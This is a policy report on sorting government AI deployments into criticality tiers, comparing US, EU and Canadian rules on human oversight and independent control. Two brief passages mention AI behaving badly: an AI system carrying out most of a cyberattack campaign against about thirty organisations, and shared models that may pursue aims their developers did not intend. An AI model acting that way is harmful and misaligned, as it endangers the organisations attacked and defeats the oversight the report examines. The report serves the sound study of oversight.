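# Tiering government uses of AI by criticality: where independent control and human oversight are required

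## What does it mean to tier government uses of AI?

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) for work as different as answering letters, detecting fraud, advising judges and choosing military targets. Tiering means sorting these uses into classes, called tiers, and attaching a fixed set of requirements to each tier. Officials sort uses by deployment. A deployment is one AI system that one public body puts to one use, together with its data, its permissions and the staff who work with it. Each deployment's tier depends on its criticality, which is how much harm follows if it errs, stops, or is taken over by someone who turns it against its user.

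Any tiering scheme has to address both human oversight and independent control, which are easy to confuse. Human oversight concerns who checks what the system does and whether they have the information, time and authority to correct or stop it. A government has independent control to the extent that it can run, inspect, change and keep using a system without the consent of an outside company or state.

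### Why governments sort at all

Checking AI decisions takes a lot of staff time. If an agency uses AI to decide 10,000 claims a day and an official spends ten minutes reviewing each decision, the reviews take about 1,700 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 200 people. Review also causes delay, as Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) point out in *AI and Human Oversight*, and in an emergency the delay can itself do harm.

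Independent control can be very expensive. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the cost of leading-edge AI multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, and two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind it. Most governments could not build a leading model for one purpose, let alone for all of them.

A single rule for every government use of AI would fail whether it was strict or loose. A strict rule would make a ministry get senior approval for a tool that tidies up meeting notes and would occupy reviewers with uses that could hurt nobody, while a loose one would let through a system that can get someone killed or jailed. The European Union's AI Act has its own classes for much the same reason, and *Recital 26*, on the European Commission's site, calls for rules that fit the "intensity and scope of the risks". The OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement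 for unlocking trustworthy AI* also advises governments to apply safeguards in proportion to risk.

A government department that deploys AI runs the same risks as a company, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds the risks that come with exercising public power. Someone who needs a disability benefit can usually apply to only one state, whereas an unhappy bank customer can change banks.

Tiering also has a drawback. A tier reflects the harm expected across a whole class of uses, so someone wronged by a "low-risk" system gets weaker protection because most other people affected by that class were not harmed.

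### How a tier works

Canada's federal government, for example, tiers automated decisions with a questionnaire, which officials complete before their department lets software make or support an administrative decision. The questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. The risk questions cover the algorithm, the data, the kind of decision and its effects on people's rights, health and economic interests. If a project earns at least 80 per cent of the precaution points, its risk score falls by 15 per cent. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the project in one of four impact levels, with breaks at 25, 50 and 75 per cent.

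The level then determines the department's duties. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system at Level I or II may issue decisions with no direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. Before it operates, a Level III system also needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Staff training requirements rise from none at Level I to recurring courses, with proof of completion, at Level IV.

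A project with 95 risk points scores 56 per cent, which puts it in Level III, where a human must make the final decision. A good score for precautions lowers the total to about 81 points, or 48 per cent, and that duty no longer applies. This seems slightly inconsistent with another of the scheme's rules, that carrying out a level's duties does not lower the level. The second rule has to be right, because otherwise a dangerous use could adopt its required safeguards, drop to a lower level and no longer have to keep them.

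The department answers the questionnaire when design begins and again before launch, and must update it when the system's functions or scope change. So the tier applies to a use as it stands at a given time, and the same software can need a new tier a year later.

### Four uses

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir for the US military, proposes targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The Decoder, drawing on the Washington Post, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets, each with coordinates and a priority. How much people still have to do depends on the settings. *Special Report*, Rozouvan's article for the defence publisher Janes, describes one arrangement in which a human operator approves a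 target and the software connects everything else from sensor to weapon.

A model that decides disability claims would read an applicant's medical evidence, apply the eligibility rules and grant or refuse the benefit. In practice, the line between deciding and helping to decide is blurry, but little depends on the distinction in Canada. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* places systems that only assist an officer within the directive's scope, even when the officer makes the final decision.

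US federal courts use a tool called the PTRA, described on the U.S. Courts' *Pretrial Risk Assessment* page, to score defendants for release before trial. It estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court, be arrested again or break the conditions of release. The tool draws on hundreds of thousands of past cases and weighs factors such as criminal history, employment, citizenship and substance use, according to the U.S. Courts' *Pretrial Services* page. An officer combines the score with professional judgement and recommends release or detention, and a judge decides. The tool uses simple statistics by current standards, but Canada's definition of an automated decision system would still cover it.

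In the remaining use, an AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions, watches a network during a cyberattack and disconnects computers that look infected. Defenders want this because attackers have automated too. Woodward and Rogoyski write that in a campaign detected in September 2025 by Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, an AI system did an estimated eighty to ninety per cent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations. But a defending agent can disconnect a healthy computer by mistake, and that computer might belong to an emergency dispatcher.

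### Oversight, control and machine autonomy

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when necessary to reduce risk. Overseers need not approve every output. Someone who tracks error rates over several weeks and orders a retraining is also overseeing the system.

According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), human oversight works only if the overseer can take an action that averts the harm, knows that the harm is coming and which action would stop it, has the self-control to act, and wants to act. A clerk who isn't allowed to depart from a score lacks the power to prevent harm, and a judge who sees the score but not what it is based on lacks the necessary knowledge. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible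 for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

Machine autonomy is how far an AI system acts without a person approving each step. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak one that only does calculations run all day unsupervised. The word "autonomy" on its own can be confusing, because writers on national policy use it for something else. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), for instance, defines sovereign AI partly by a state's "operational autonomy" over data, computing and safety controls, which concerns independent control.

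Independent control comes in degrees, from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that a weakness in one technical layer limits control in every layer above it, so a government may keep a model on its own servers and still depend on whoever maintains the software it runs on.

Governments can suddenly lose control over the AI they use. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Careful human review on their side would not have helped.

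Pretrial risk scoring shows that control over a tool and the need for human oversight are separate questions. The federal courts do not depend on an outside owner for the PTRA, because their own Administrative Office developed it. That control does not weaken the case for close human review, even if every copy runs on the courts' own computers, because the score bears on whether a person whom the law presumes innocent waits for trial at home or in jail. COMPAS is a commercial tool for the same job, and NAPSA, the US association of pretrial services agencies, quotes researchers who object that its owner refuses to share the factors and weights. A court that uses COMPAS needs at least as much oversight but has much less control. The lack of control also weakens the oversight, since a judge cannot question a weighting that the owner keeps secret. This secrecy is a choice, since the nine factors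 and the scoring method of another tool, the Public Safety Assessment, are public, as APPR, a US pretrial reform project, notes.

A use can also require independent control without requiring human approval of each action. For example, a cyber agent may act without anyone approving each disconnection, but the government may still be unable to accept a supplier who could switch the agent off during an attack.

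Canada's directive requires more human review as the impact level rises, but the government's rights over proprietary software are the same at every level. The department must hold a copy of each released version, and the government keeps the right to test the system and bring in outside auditors when an audit or investigation requires it.

### What makes a use critical

*Article 7* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to weigh several factors before adding a use to the Act's high-risk class, including the intensity of the harm, the number of people it could affect, how far they depend on the outcome, and how easily the outcome can be reversed. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public bodies classify each use by type of risk, sensitivity of the sector and reversibility of error. With a little added from practice, such lists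 can be reduced to five main factors.

Severity is how bad the outcome could be for the people it affects, and reversibility is whether anyone can undo it. On Canada's scale, the impacts of Level I decisions are often "reversible and brief", while those of Level IV decisions are often "irreversible and perpetual". Many cases fall between the two. For example, an appeal can restore a disability benefit, but not the flat that the claimant lost while waiting. Under Article 7 of the AI Act, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

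The number of people affected matters more for software than for staff, because software repeats the same error across cases. A harsh claims model affects every applicant, not just the people on one caseworker's caseload.

Speed is the time between an output and its consequences, relative to the time a person needs to check the output. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026). The cyber agent is meant to act fast, which is a problem for schemes that require more human involvement as risk rises. Kandikatla and Radeljić reserve light supervision, where the system acts and a person steps in on anomalies, for low-risk systems. An agent that can take a ministry offline is hardly low-risk, but nobody has time to approve each of its actions. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) looks more workable because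 it includes a fully automated mode for critical infrastructure, within preset safety limits and with fallback mechanisms.

A fallback is another system or a manual procedure that can take over when the main one fails. It has the most bearing on how much independent control an agency needs, because an agency that can return to paper for a month depends less on its supplier. Fallbacks also become less reliable over time. An agency that has let its experienced caseworkers go may still have the manual procedure in writing but no staff who can carry it out.

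Combining the ingredients is harder than listing them. Canada adds up points, which lets mild answers dilute a severe one. The impact questions carry at most 52 of the 169 points, slightly fewer than the questions about data. A project with the worst possible answers on impact and no points anywhere else would score 31 per cent, which is Level II. This example is artificial, because a real project that harmful would surely score points elsewhere, but it shows that adding points is a choice. A scheme could instead let the single worst ingredient set the tier, though this would move many more uses into higher tiers.

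### One model, many tiers

Unlike the PTRA, which does one job, a general-purpose model does many. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for AI that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can then summarise documents, write computer code, produce images or operate a computer. The developer does not have to build the model for benefits work or for war. A public body or its contractor turns the same model into quite different deployments by adding instructions, documents and permissions.

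A tier has to apply to a deployment rather than to a model, because the same model can be used for tasks of very different criticality. For example, people use Claude, a general-purpose model, for writing and programming, and The Decoder reports that it is also part of the US military's Maven system. If Claude itself were assigned to a tier, either an official would need a commander's approval to have a press release shortened, or a list of targets would need no one's approval.

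A good record in one deployment is also weak evidence about the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that leading systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. A tool's use can also change after it is bought. For example, a benefits office might buy a tool to summarise medical files, and someone might later change the instructions so that the summaries end with a suggested verdict. This is a different deployment and needs a fresh assessment, even though the office has bought nothing new.

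Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so many public bodies rent from the same few companies. A defect in a shared model can affect uses in every tier. One such defect is misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. If a ministry loses access to the model, its least and most critical uses may also stop on the same day.

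## Which government uses do existing rules single out for human oversight?

The United States, the European Union and Canada each classify civilian government uses of AI and require more human oversight for some of them. The US classifies uses by how heavily a decision relies on the AI's output, the EU by the system's purpose, and Canada by a points score. The same tool can therefore fall into one of the most closely supervised categories in one jurisdiction and an ordinary category in another.

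Software that flags benefit claims for fraud investigation is a good test case for all of these rules. An investigator reviews each flagged claim and makes the decision, but the software chooses which claimants are investigated. A claimant whose payments stop during the investigation may see little difference between being flagged and being refused.

### The US test for high-impact AI

The US rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known by its number, M-25-21. It was issued by the Office of Management and Budget, the part of the president's executive office that instructs federal agencies on how to run themselves. The memorandum binds executive agencies but does not cover AI inside national security systems, and the intelligence agencies need not follow its risk practices.

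It has one special class, high-impact AI. A use belongs in this class when the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant legal or practical effect on any of several interests. These include civil rights and privacy; access to housing, credit, jobs and government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure; and sensitive government property or information.

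The list of interests is so broad that most of what an agency does to the public would affect one of them. The main limit on the class is therefore the phrase "principal basis", which the memorandum does not define. The wording is "a" principal basis, so a decision can presumably have more than one. According to a footnote, AI can play a part in a sensitive decision without meeting the test. But a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency cannot remove it from the class just by having a person oversee it.

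Fifteen purposes carry a presumption of high impact. They include:

- safety-critical functions of infrastructure and emergency services;
- robots and vehicles that could seriously injure someone;
- diagnosis, and the allocation of care under public insurance;
- identifying suspects, forecasting crime, and decisions on bail, sentencing or parole;
- risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter or stay;
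- decisions on benefits, and the detection of fraud against government services;
- hiring, pay and dismissal of federal staff.

An official who thinks that a listed use falls outside the definition must put the reasons in writing and notify the agency's Chief AI Officer. The agency must publish a summary, and the officer can reverse the official's decision at any time. But read literally, the presumption covers only AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision. The list therefore settles whether the effect is serious enough, but officials must still judge whether the AI is a principal basis for the decision, which is the harder question.

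The list also covers less than its wording suggests. It includes pretrial release, but the memorandum binds only the executive branch, so it does not cover the PTRA, the risk score that federal courts use before trial.

An earlier memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), had separate categories for safety-impacting AI and rights-impacting AI. M-25-21 replaced it and merged the two categories into one. A single category is easier to administer, and many uses threaten both safety and rights. But the same requirements now apply to a system that controls traffic signals and one that screens housing applications, although the first may need a fast automatic shutdown and the second a good appeals process.

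### What US agencies must do

High-impact uses must follow seven minimum practices. Before launch, the agency tests the system under realistic conditions and writes an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefit, data, costs and possible effects on people's rights. Someone inside the agency who had no part in developing the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The other five practices are monitoring, training for the staff who operate the system, human oversight, appeals, and a way for users and the public to give feedback.

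The practice on human oversight is loosely worded. Agencies must provide oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. The practice does not require a person to approve each output. The memorandum's example is an automatic safety mechanism that must act at once, so waiting for human approval would defeat its purpose. The agency must still determine who oversees the mechanism and who is accountable for it. The same reasoning would apply to a cyber agent that disconnects infected computers.

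The rule on appeals is more concrete. People affected by an AI-enabled decision must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". So the clearest human role in the US scheme comes after the decision, and it depends on the affected person noticing a problem and complaining.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they follow these practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI function. This is a strong sanction as written, but there are two ways to avoid it.

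The first exemption is for a pilot of limited scale and duration that the Chief AI Officer has certified. People must be able to opt in or out where possible, and the agency still applies the minimum practices where practicable.

The other is a waiver, which only the Chief AI Officer can grant. After a written risk assessment, the officer can waive one or more practices for a particular system on finding that compliance would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year and report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. The second ground is a bit troubling, because the more an agency depends on a system, the stronger its argument for skipping the safeguards.

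### The EU's banned and high-risk uses

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies to companies as well as public bodies. It bans some practices, imposes heavy duties on high-risk AI systems, requires transparency from certain others, such as chatbots, and leaves the rest mostly unregulated. It does not cover military or national security uses.

Several of the bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act matter mainly to governments. Nobody may use AI for social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them badly in unrelated settings or more harshly than their behaviour warrants. Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. The Act also bans building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images, reading emotions at work or in schools (except for medical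 or safety reasons), and using biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions.

Live facial recognition by police in public places is illegal too, except for narrow purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim or stopping an imminent terrorist attack. Even then, a judge or an independent authority must normally authorise the use beforehand, and the police may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based on the system's output alone. Two further bans took effect on 2 December 2026, one on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and the other on AI that makes child sexual abuse material.

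A system can be high-risk by two routes. It may be a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as a medical device. Or its intended purpose may appear in the European Union's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024), which covers eight areas. Governments mostly meet the second route. The entries that concern them most are these:

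- **Benefits and emergency services:** judging eligibility for essential benefits and services; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them; sorting emergency calls and dispatching help.
- **Policing:** assessing who may become a victim, offend or reoffend; lie detectors; judging the reliability of evidence; profiling people during investigations.
- **Migration:** lie detectors; assessing the risk that a traveller poses; helping officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications; identifying people, other than by checking travel documents.
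- **Courts and elections:** helping judges to research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case; influencing how people vote.

Other entries, including remote biometric identification, school admissions, recruitment, and safety components in road traffic and energy supply, apply to both public and private users. The list is exhaustive, so a dangerous use that its drafters did not foresee is not covered until the European Commission adds it.

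The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) explain how it interprets the list. The guidelines are not binding, but they will probably become a benchmark for the authorities that enforce the Act, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). The guidelines state that human involvement does not take a system off the list. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a company cannot cite it as a reason to put a system in a lower class.

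### The exceptions and who applies them

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the high-risk class if it does one of four limited tasks. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders or spotting duplicates. It may improve work that a person has finished, without changing the result. It may compare finished decisions with earlier ones and report discrepancies, provided that a person properly reviews the case before anything changes. Or it may do preparatory work for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions a caseworker will need.

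The European Commission reads these exceptions narrowly. A system that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" doesn't qualify for the exception for procedural tasks. A chatbot that tells a caseworker an applicant's age can be exempt, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility is high-risk. Developers also can't avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a system into parts that look harmless, because the Commission's guidelines treat the parts as one system if together they materially influence a decision.

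The example of a tool that summarises medical reports for decisions on healthcare benefits is harder to accept. The tool can be exempt because it only summarises and the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This does not fit well with the principle that human involvement does not change the class. The exemption also relies on the caseworker going back to the reports, although the tool was probably bought to save that time. The tool would lose the exemption if its summaries ended with a suggested decision, because a recommendation on a specific case is more than preparation.

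A system that profiles people cannot use any of the four exceptions. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or likely behaviour. A customs system that scores the risk of a shipment from its route and contents does not profile anyone, but one that scores the importer as an individual probably does. The exceptions therefore mostly apply to tools that handle paperwork, and a tool that rates people stays high-risk however small its part in the decision.

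In the EU, the provider of the system, often a private company, decides whether an exception applies. It must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database, and the authorities can ask to see the assessment. US agencies and Canadian departments classify their own uses under their schemes, whereas an EU ministry may buy a tool that the vendor has already classified.

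Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a body that gives an ordinary AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A benefits office that builds an eligibility checker on a general-purpose chatbot could therefore have all of a provider's duties and no right to the vendor's help.

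### Oversight duties and dates in the EU

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it goes wrong, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the output and stop the system safely. They must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Article 26 obliges the body that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

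These duties cover an overseer's knowledge and power in some detail. They do less about motive, since no design feature makes a busy caseworker want to disagree with the machine. They require a person to approve every output only in remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can drop the second check if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration and border control, the fields where governments would most want to use such systems.

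Most of this does not apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the necessary technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The European Parliament voted for a delay by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The resulting amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moves the start to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products.

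European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows the Act taking full effect in 2028. But if a high-risk system for public authorities is already on the market or in service when the duties begin, its provider and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless a significant change to its design makes the duties apply sooner. This grace period applies to the type and model of system, so in 2029 a ministry could install a new copy of a tool that another ministry first used in 2027 and still have until August 2030.

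### Canada's points

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets impact levels by the department's score on the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, rather than by a list of uses or a single test. The directive requires a person to make the final decision only at Levels III and IV.

The line between Levels II and III therefore matters most for human oversight. It lies at about 85 risk points, but a system with good precautions has its score reduced by 15 per cent, so it stays at Level II until its original score reaches about 100. A system with an original score between 85 and 99 points needs a person to make the final decision only if it doesn't qualify for the reduction.

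Similar bands surround the other two lines, at roughly 43 to 49 points and 127 to 149. Together, the three bands cover about a quarter of the scale. In the highest band, good precautions lower a system from Level IV to Level III. A Level III system still needs a human decision-maker, but the department's most senior official can approve it instead of the Treasury Board.

A points system can cover a use that no lawmaker foresaw, which an exhaustive list cannot, and it can sort uses into more than two levels. But the score depends on dozens of separate judgements by the people who want to launch the AI system, and an outsider will find it much harder to dispute a total of 83 than to point to an entry on a list.

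### A fraud flag under all three

Suppose a benefits agency trains a model on past fraud cases. The model scores each new claim for sickness benefit using the claimant's income, address and earlier claims, and sends the highest-scoring claims to investigators. Payment on those claims stops until an investigator decides whether they are fraudulent.

This tool is clearly high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The Commission's draft guidelines describe almost the same case, including the human who takes over after the flag. According to the guidelines, the flag influences access to the benefit because it exposes a claim to scrutiny, delay or suspension. The Act's exceptions don't apply, since predicting whether a person is cheating is profiling. The Act is more lenient with banks, because its entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, while its entry on public benefits has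 no such exclusion.

Two details reduce the effect. An agency that starts using the tool before December 2027 may have until August 2030 to comply. The entry also covers benefits and services, and the Commission does not read these as including tax remission. A government that delivers support through the tax system could therefore use much the same model on remission requests without coming under this entry.

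In the United States, fraud detection is on the list of presumed high-impact purposes, but the answer depends on which decision the official has in mind. If it is whether to refuse the claim, the agency can argue that the investigator's findings are the principal basis and the score was only a tip. But the score is nearly the only basis for the decision to investigate and stop payment.

The second reading seems better. According to the memorandum, AI can create risk even without an obvious decision, for example when a system runs in the background. A claimant who goes six weeks without money has also suffered a material effect, whatever the investigator concludes. But an official could defend the first reading in good faith, particularly if payments continued during the investigation. Under that reading, the tool would need none of the seven practices.

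Canada's directive covers the tool because it applies even to systems that only assist an officer. The level depends on the answers to the questionnaire. If the tool scored 90 points, good precautions would move it from Level III to Level II. This would change little for the claimant, because an investigator already makes the final decision on every flagged claim, which meets the main requirement of Level III. The department, however, would no longer need the senior official's approval or have to meet some of the training requirements.

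None of the schemes requires a person to approve a flag before payment stops. The EU rules require that someone be able to override the tool. The US rules, if they apply, require someone to monitor it and hear appeals. Canada's rule for Level III concerns the final decision. All of them can allow the model's output alone to determine whose money is held back, as long as a person later decides who keeps it.

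The results differ again if the agency replaces machine learning with hand-written rules, such as flagging every claim from an address with more than four claimants. Such a filter could delay the same payments, but the US memorandum excludes systems whose behaviour people have defined entirely through rules, and the AI Act's definition of AI also excludes simple systems of this kind. Canada's directive still applies because it covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including rules-based software. Canada has the better rule here, since it hardly matters to claimants whether a machine-learning model or a hand-written rule flagged their claim.

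US rules can be stricter than the EU's, as they are on translation. The Commission's guidelines exempt software that translates benefit applications from a foreign language, because translation does not decide eligibility. The US memorandum includes translation among its fifteen presumed high-impact purposes when it directly informs an agency's decision. The US approach has some merit, since a caseworker who can't read the original has no way to notice that the software turned "I cannot work" into "I do not work".

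All three schemes cover oversight in much more detail than independent control. A US agency that cannot see inside a vendor's model may test it by querying it, or by giving the vendor test data and receiving the results. The memorandum also advises agencies to consider contract terms against lock-in, but this advice applies to AI purchases in general and is no stricter for high-impact uses. The AI Act requires the supplier of a model inside a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access it will give. This helps with inspection but would not keep the model running if the supplier withdrew it. In Canada, the government's rights over the software do not increase with the impact level either. A fraud tool could therefore meet every requirement of its tier and still stop working if a foreign company switched it off.

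| Scheme | What it classifies | Trigger | Number of tiers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | An executive agency's use of AI | The output is a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effect | Two: high-impact and everything else | Seven minimum practices, including suitable human oversight and appeals; the agency must stop a use that does not comply, apart from pilots and waivers |
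| EU AI Act | An AI system, mainly by its intended purpose | A banned practice, an entry in Annex III without a valid exception, or a safety role in certain regulated products | Four: banned, high-risk, transparency duties only, and everything else | A ban, or for high-risk systems a design that people can oversee and trained overseers who can override it, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Canada's directive | A system that makes or supports an administrative decision | The score on a questionnaire, after any reduction for precautions | Four impact levels | No direct human involvement necessary at Levels I and II; a person makes the final decision at Levels III and IV |

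## Do agencies place their uses in the tiers the rules intend?

An agency could read the US rules in two ways for the same fraud flag, and under one reading it would not have to apply any of the seven safeguards. The first good evidence of how agencies handle such choices came in April 2026, when the deadline for the safeguards passed.

### The April 2026 deadline

The best account is FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The news site asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline of 3 April and looked at their published inventories of AI uses. The main results were:

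| Agency | Its answer | Its published inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | All practices in place; it had paused or ended any use that fell short | One high-impact use, a tool that strips out personal information |
| Veterans Affairs | Complied | Compliance details for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
| NASA | Its one high-impact use has proper safeguards | Monitoring still in progress; independent review not complete |
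| State | Ended no uses | One high-impact use retired after a pilot; no established appeals process listed for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Still checking its uses | A records system relabelled as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use unfinished |
| Energy | No reply | Two deployed uses relabelled as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | Ended no uses for non-compliance | No risk levels given |
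| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No reply | No update |

The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had found no high-impact uses in the first place.

Only Labor and Veterans Affairs appear to have finished, and Labor had only one tool. NASA's answer doesn't match its inventory. The five departments that did not answer are the biggest gap, since three of them (Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services) account for 171 of the government's 445 high-impact uses. One of those uses is Mobile Fortify, an app that lets Homeland Security agents photograph someone and confirm the person's identity by biometric matching.

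The departments that didn't publish this work may still have done it, and a partial shutdown had limited Homeland Security's operations for more than 50 days. But agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, so they have little basis for claiming short notice.

### What the inventories contain

Agencies list their AI uses every year, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines the lists. The 2025 list has more than 3,600 uses from 41 agencies, which labeled 445 of them, or 12.3%, high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). In 2024, agencies placed 351 uses, or 16.5%, in the older safety and rights categories.

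High-impact labels are very unevenly spread across agencies. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilds OMB's file, counts 215 high-impact uses at Veterans Affairs and 114 at Justice. Health and Human Services lists 447 uses, more than any other agency, and labels two of them high-impact. Differences in mission explain some of this, but two seems very low for a department concerned with public health.

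Agencies report little about safeguards. Of the 445 uses, 16 have an established appeals process, 78 have one in progress, and agencies consider appeals inapplicable to 34. Agencies gave no answer for the other 317. A blank doesn't prove that the safeguard is missing, and some of these uses are not yet in operation. But Brookings found that even among deployed high-impact uses, more than 85% lacked some of the required information.

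Waivers are rare. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department waived independent review for the tool even though it labels it as not high-impact, and such tools don't need the review. A government-wide total does not seem to be public. Under the previous rules, OMB granted year-long extensions for 206 uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. The small number of waivers now is weak evidence of compliance, because an agency that removes a tool's high-impact label doesn't need a waiver for it.

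Another 110 uses serve a purpose on the list of presumed high-impact uses, but their agencies decided they were not high-impact. That is about one for every four uses labeled high-impact.

### When the buyer or seller chooses the tier

Under all three schemes, whoever classifies a tool usually wants to use it or sell it. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the lawmakers' risk assessment as abstract, which leaves providers and deployers to judge the risk of particular systems. Even an honest official can misclassify a tool, because someone who has spent a year getting it funded will probably find it easy to believe that it is harmless.

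Canada's outside check, peer review, applies only to projects that the department itself scores at Level II or above, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. If a department wrongly scores a project at Level I, the project never reaches the reviewers who might have caught the mistake.

Ontario's purchase of AI scribes, which write up medical consultations, shows the risk of relying on a supplier's word. Vendors attested that their products met requirements such as producing comprehensive notes. The province then tested the products on two simulated consultations. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that all 20 approved vendors' systems made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and nine made things up. The vendors won approval anyway because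 accuracy counted for 4% of the score and there was no minimum score for it.

### When the wording chooses the tier

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those with a safety or rights label in 2024, 175 became high-impact and 32 lost their special status. Another eight uses gained special status. For more than half of the 32, agencies justified the change by saying the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. The memorandum's wording is "a principal basis", so agencies that actually applied the stricter test may have dropped uses in which the AI was one of two main grounds.

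Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings calls the test "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, prefers to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test is easier to apply, but without an exception for trivial roles it would cover a spellchecker in a judge's word processor.

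Whether an AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision depends on how people actually work, but whoever assigns the tier usually relies on a description of how they are meant to work. A manual might tell officers to "review the full file, with the AI summary as an aid". If they read the summary and skim the file, the description is wrong and the tier probably is too. The EU exception for preparatory work has the same weakness.

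Canada's immigration department has used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to condense visa applications into simplified views. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department maintains Chinook is a Microsoft Excel tool that makes no decisions, while immigration lawyers object that officers sometimes relied on the condensed version instead of the whole application, and both could be right. The department's description alone wouldn't exempt a new tool from Canada's directive, but the directive applies only to systems developed or procured after April 2020.

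The wording of a questionnaire can change the tier in which a system is placed. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, had 78 employees of a large industrial company use a web tool to classify their own AI systems under the EU AI Act. Several of the employees the researchers observed misread the questions on banned practices because they thought about how someone might misuse the system instead of what it was for. People with broad or unfinished systems often struggled to classify them. Of the 67 employees who were not observed, 21 had difficulty with particular questions.

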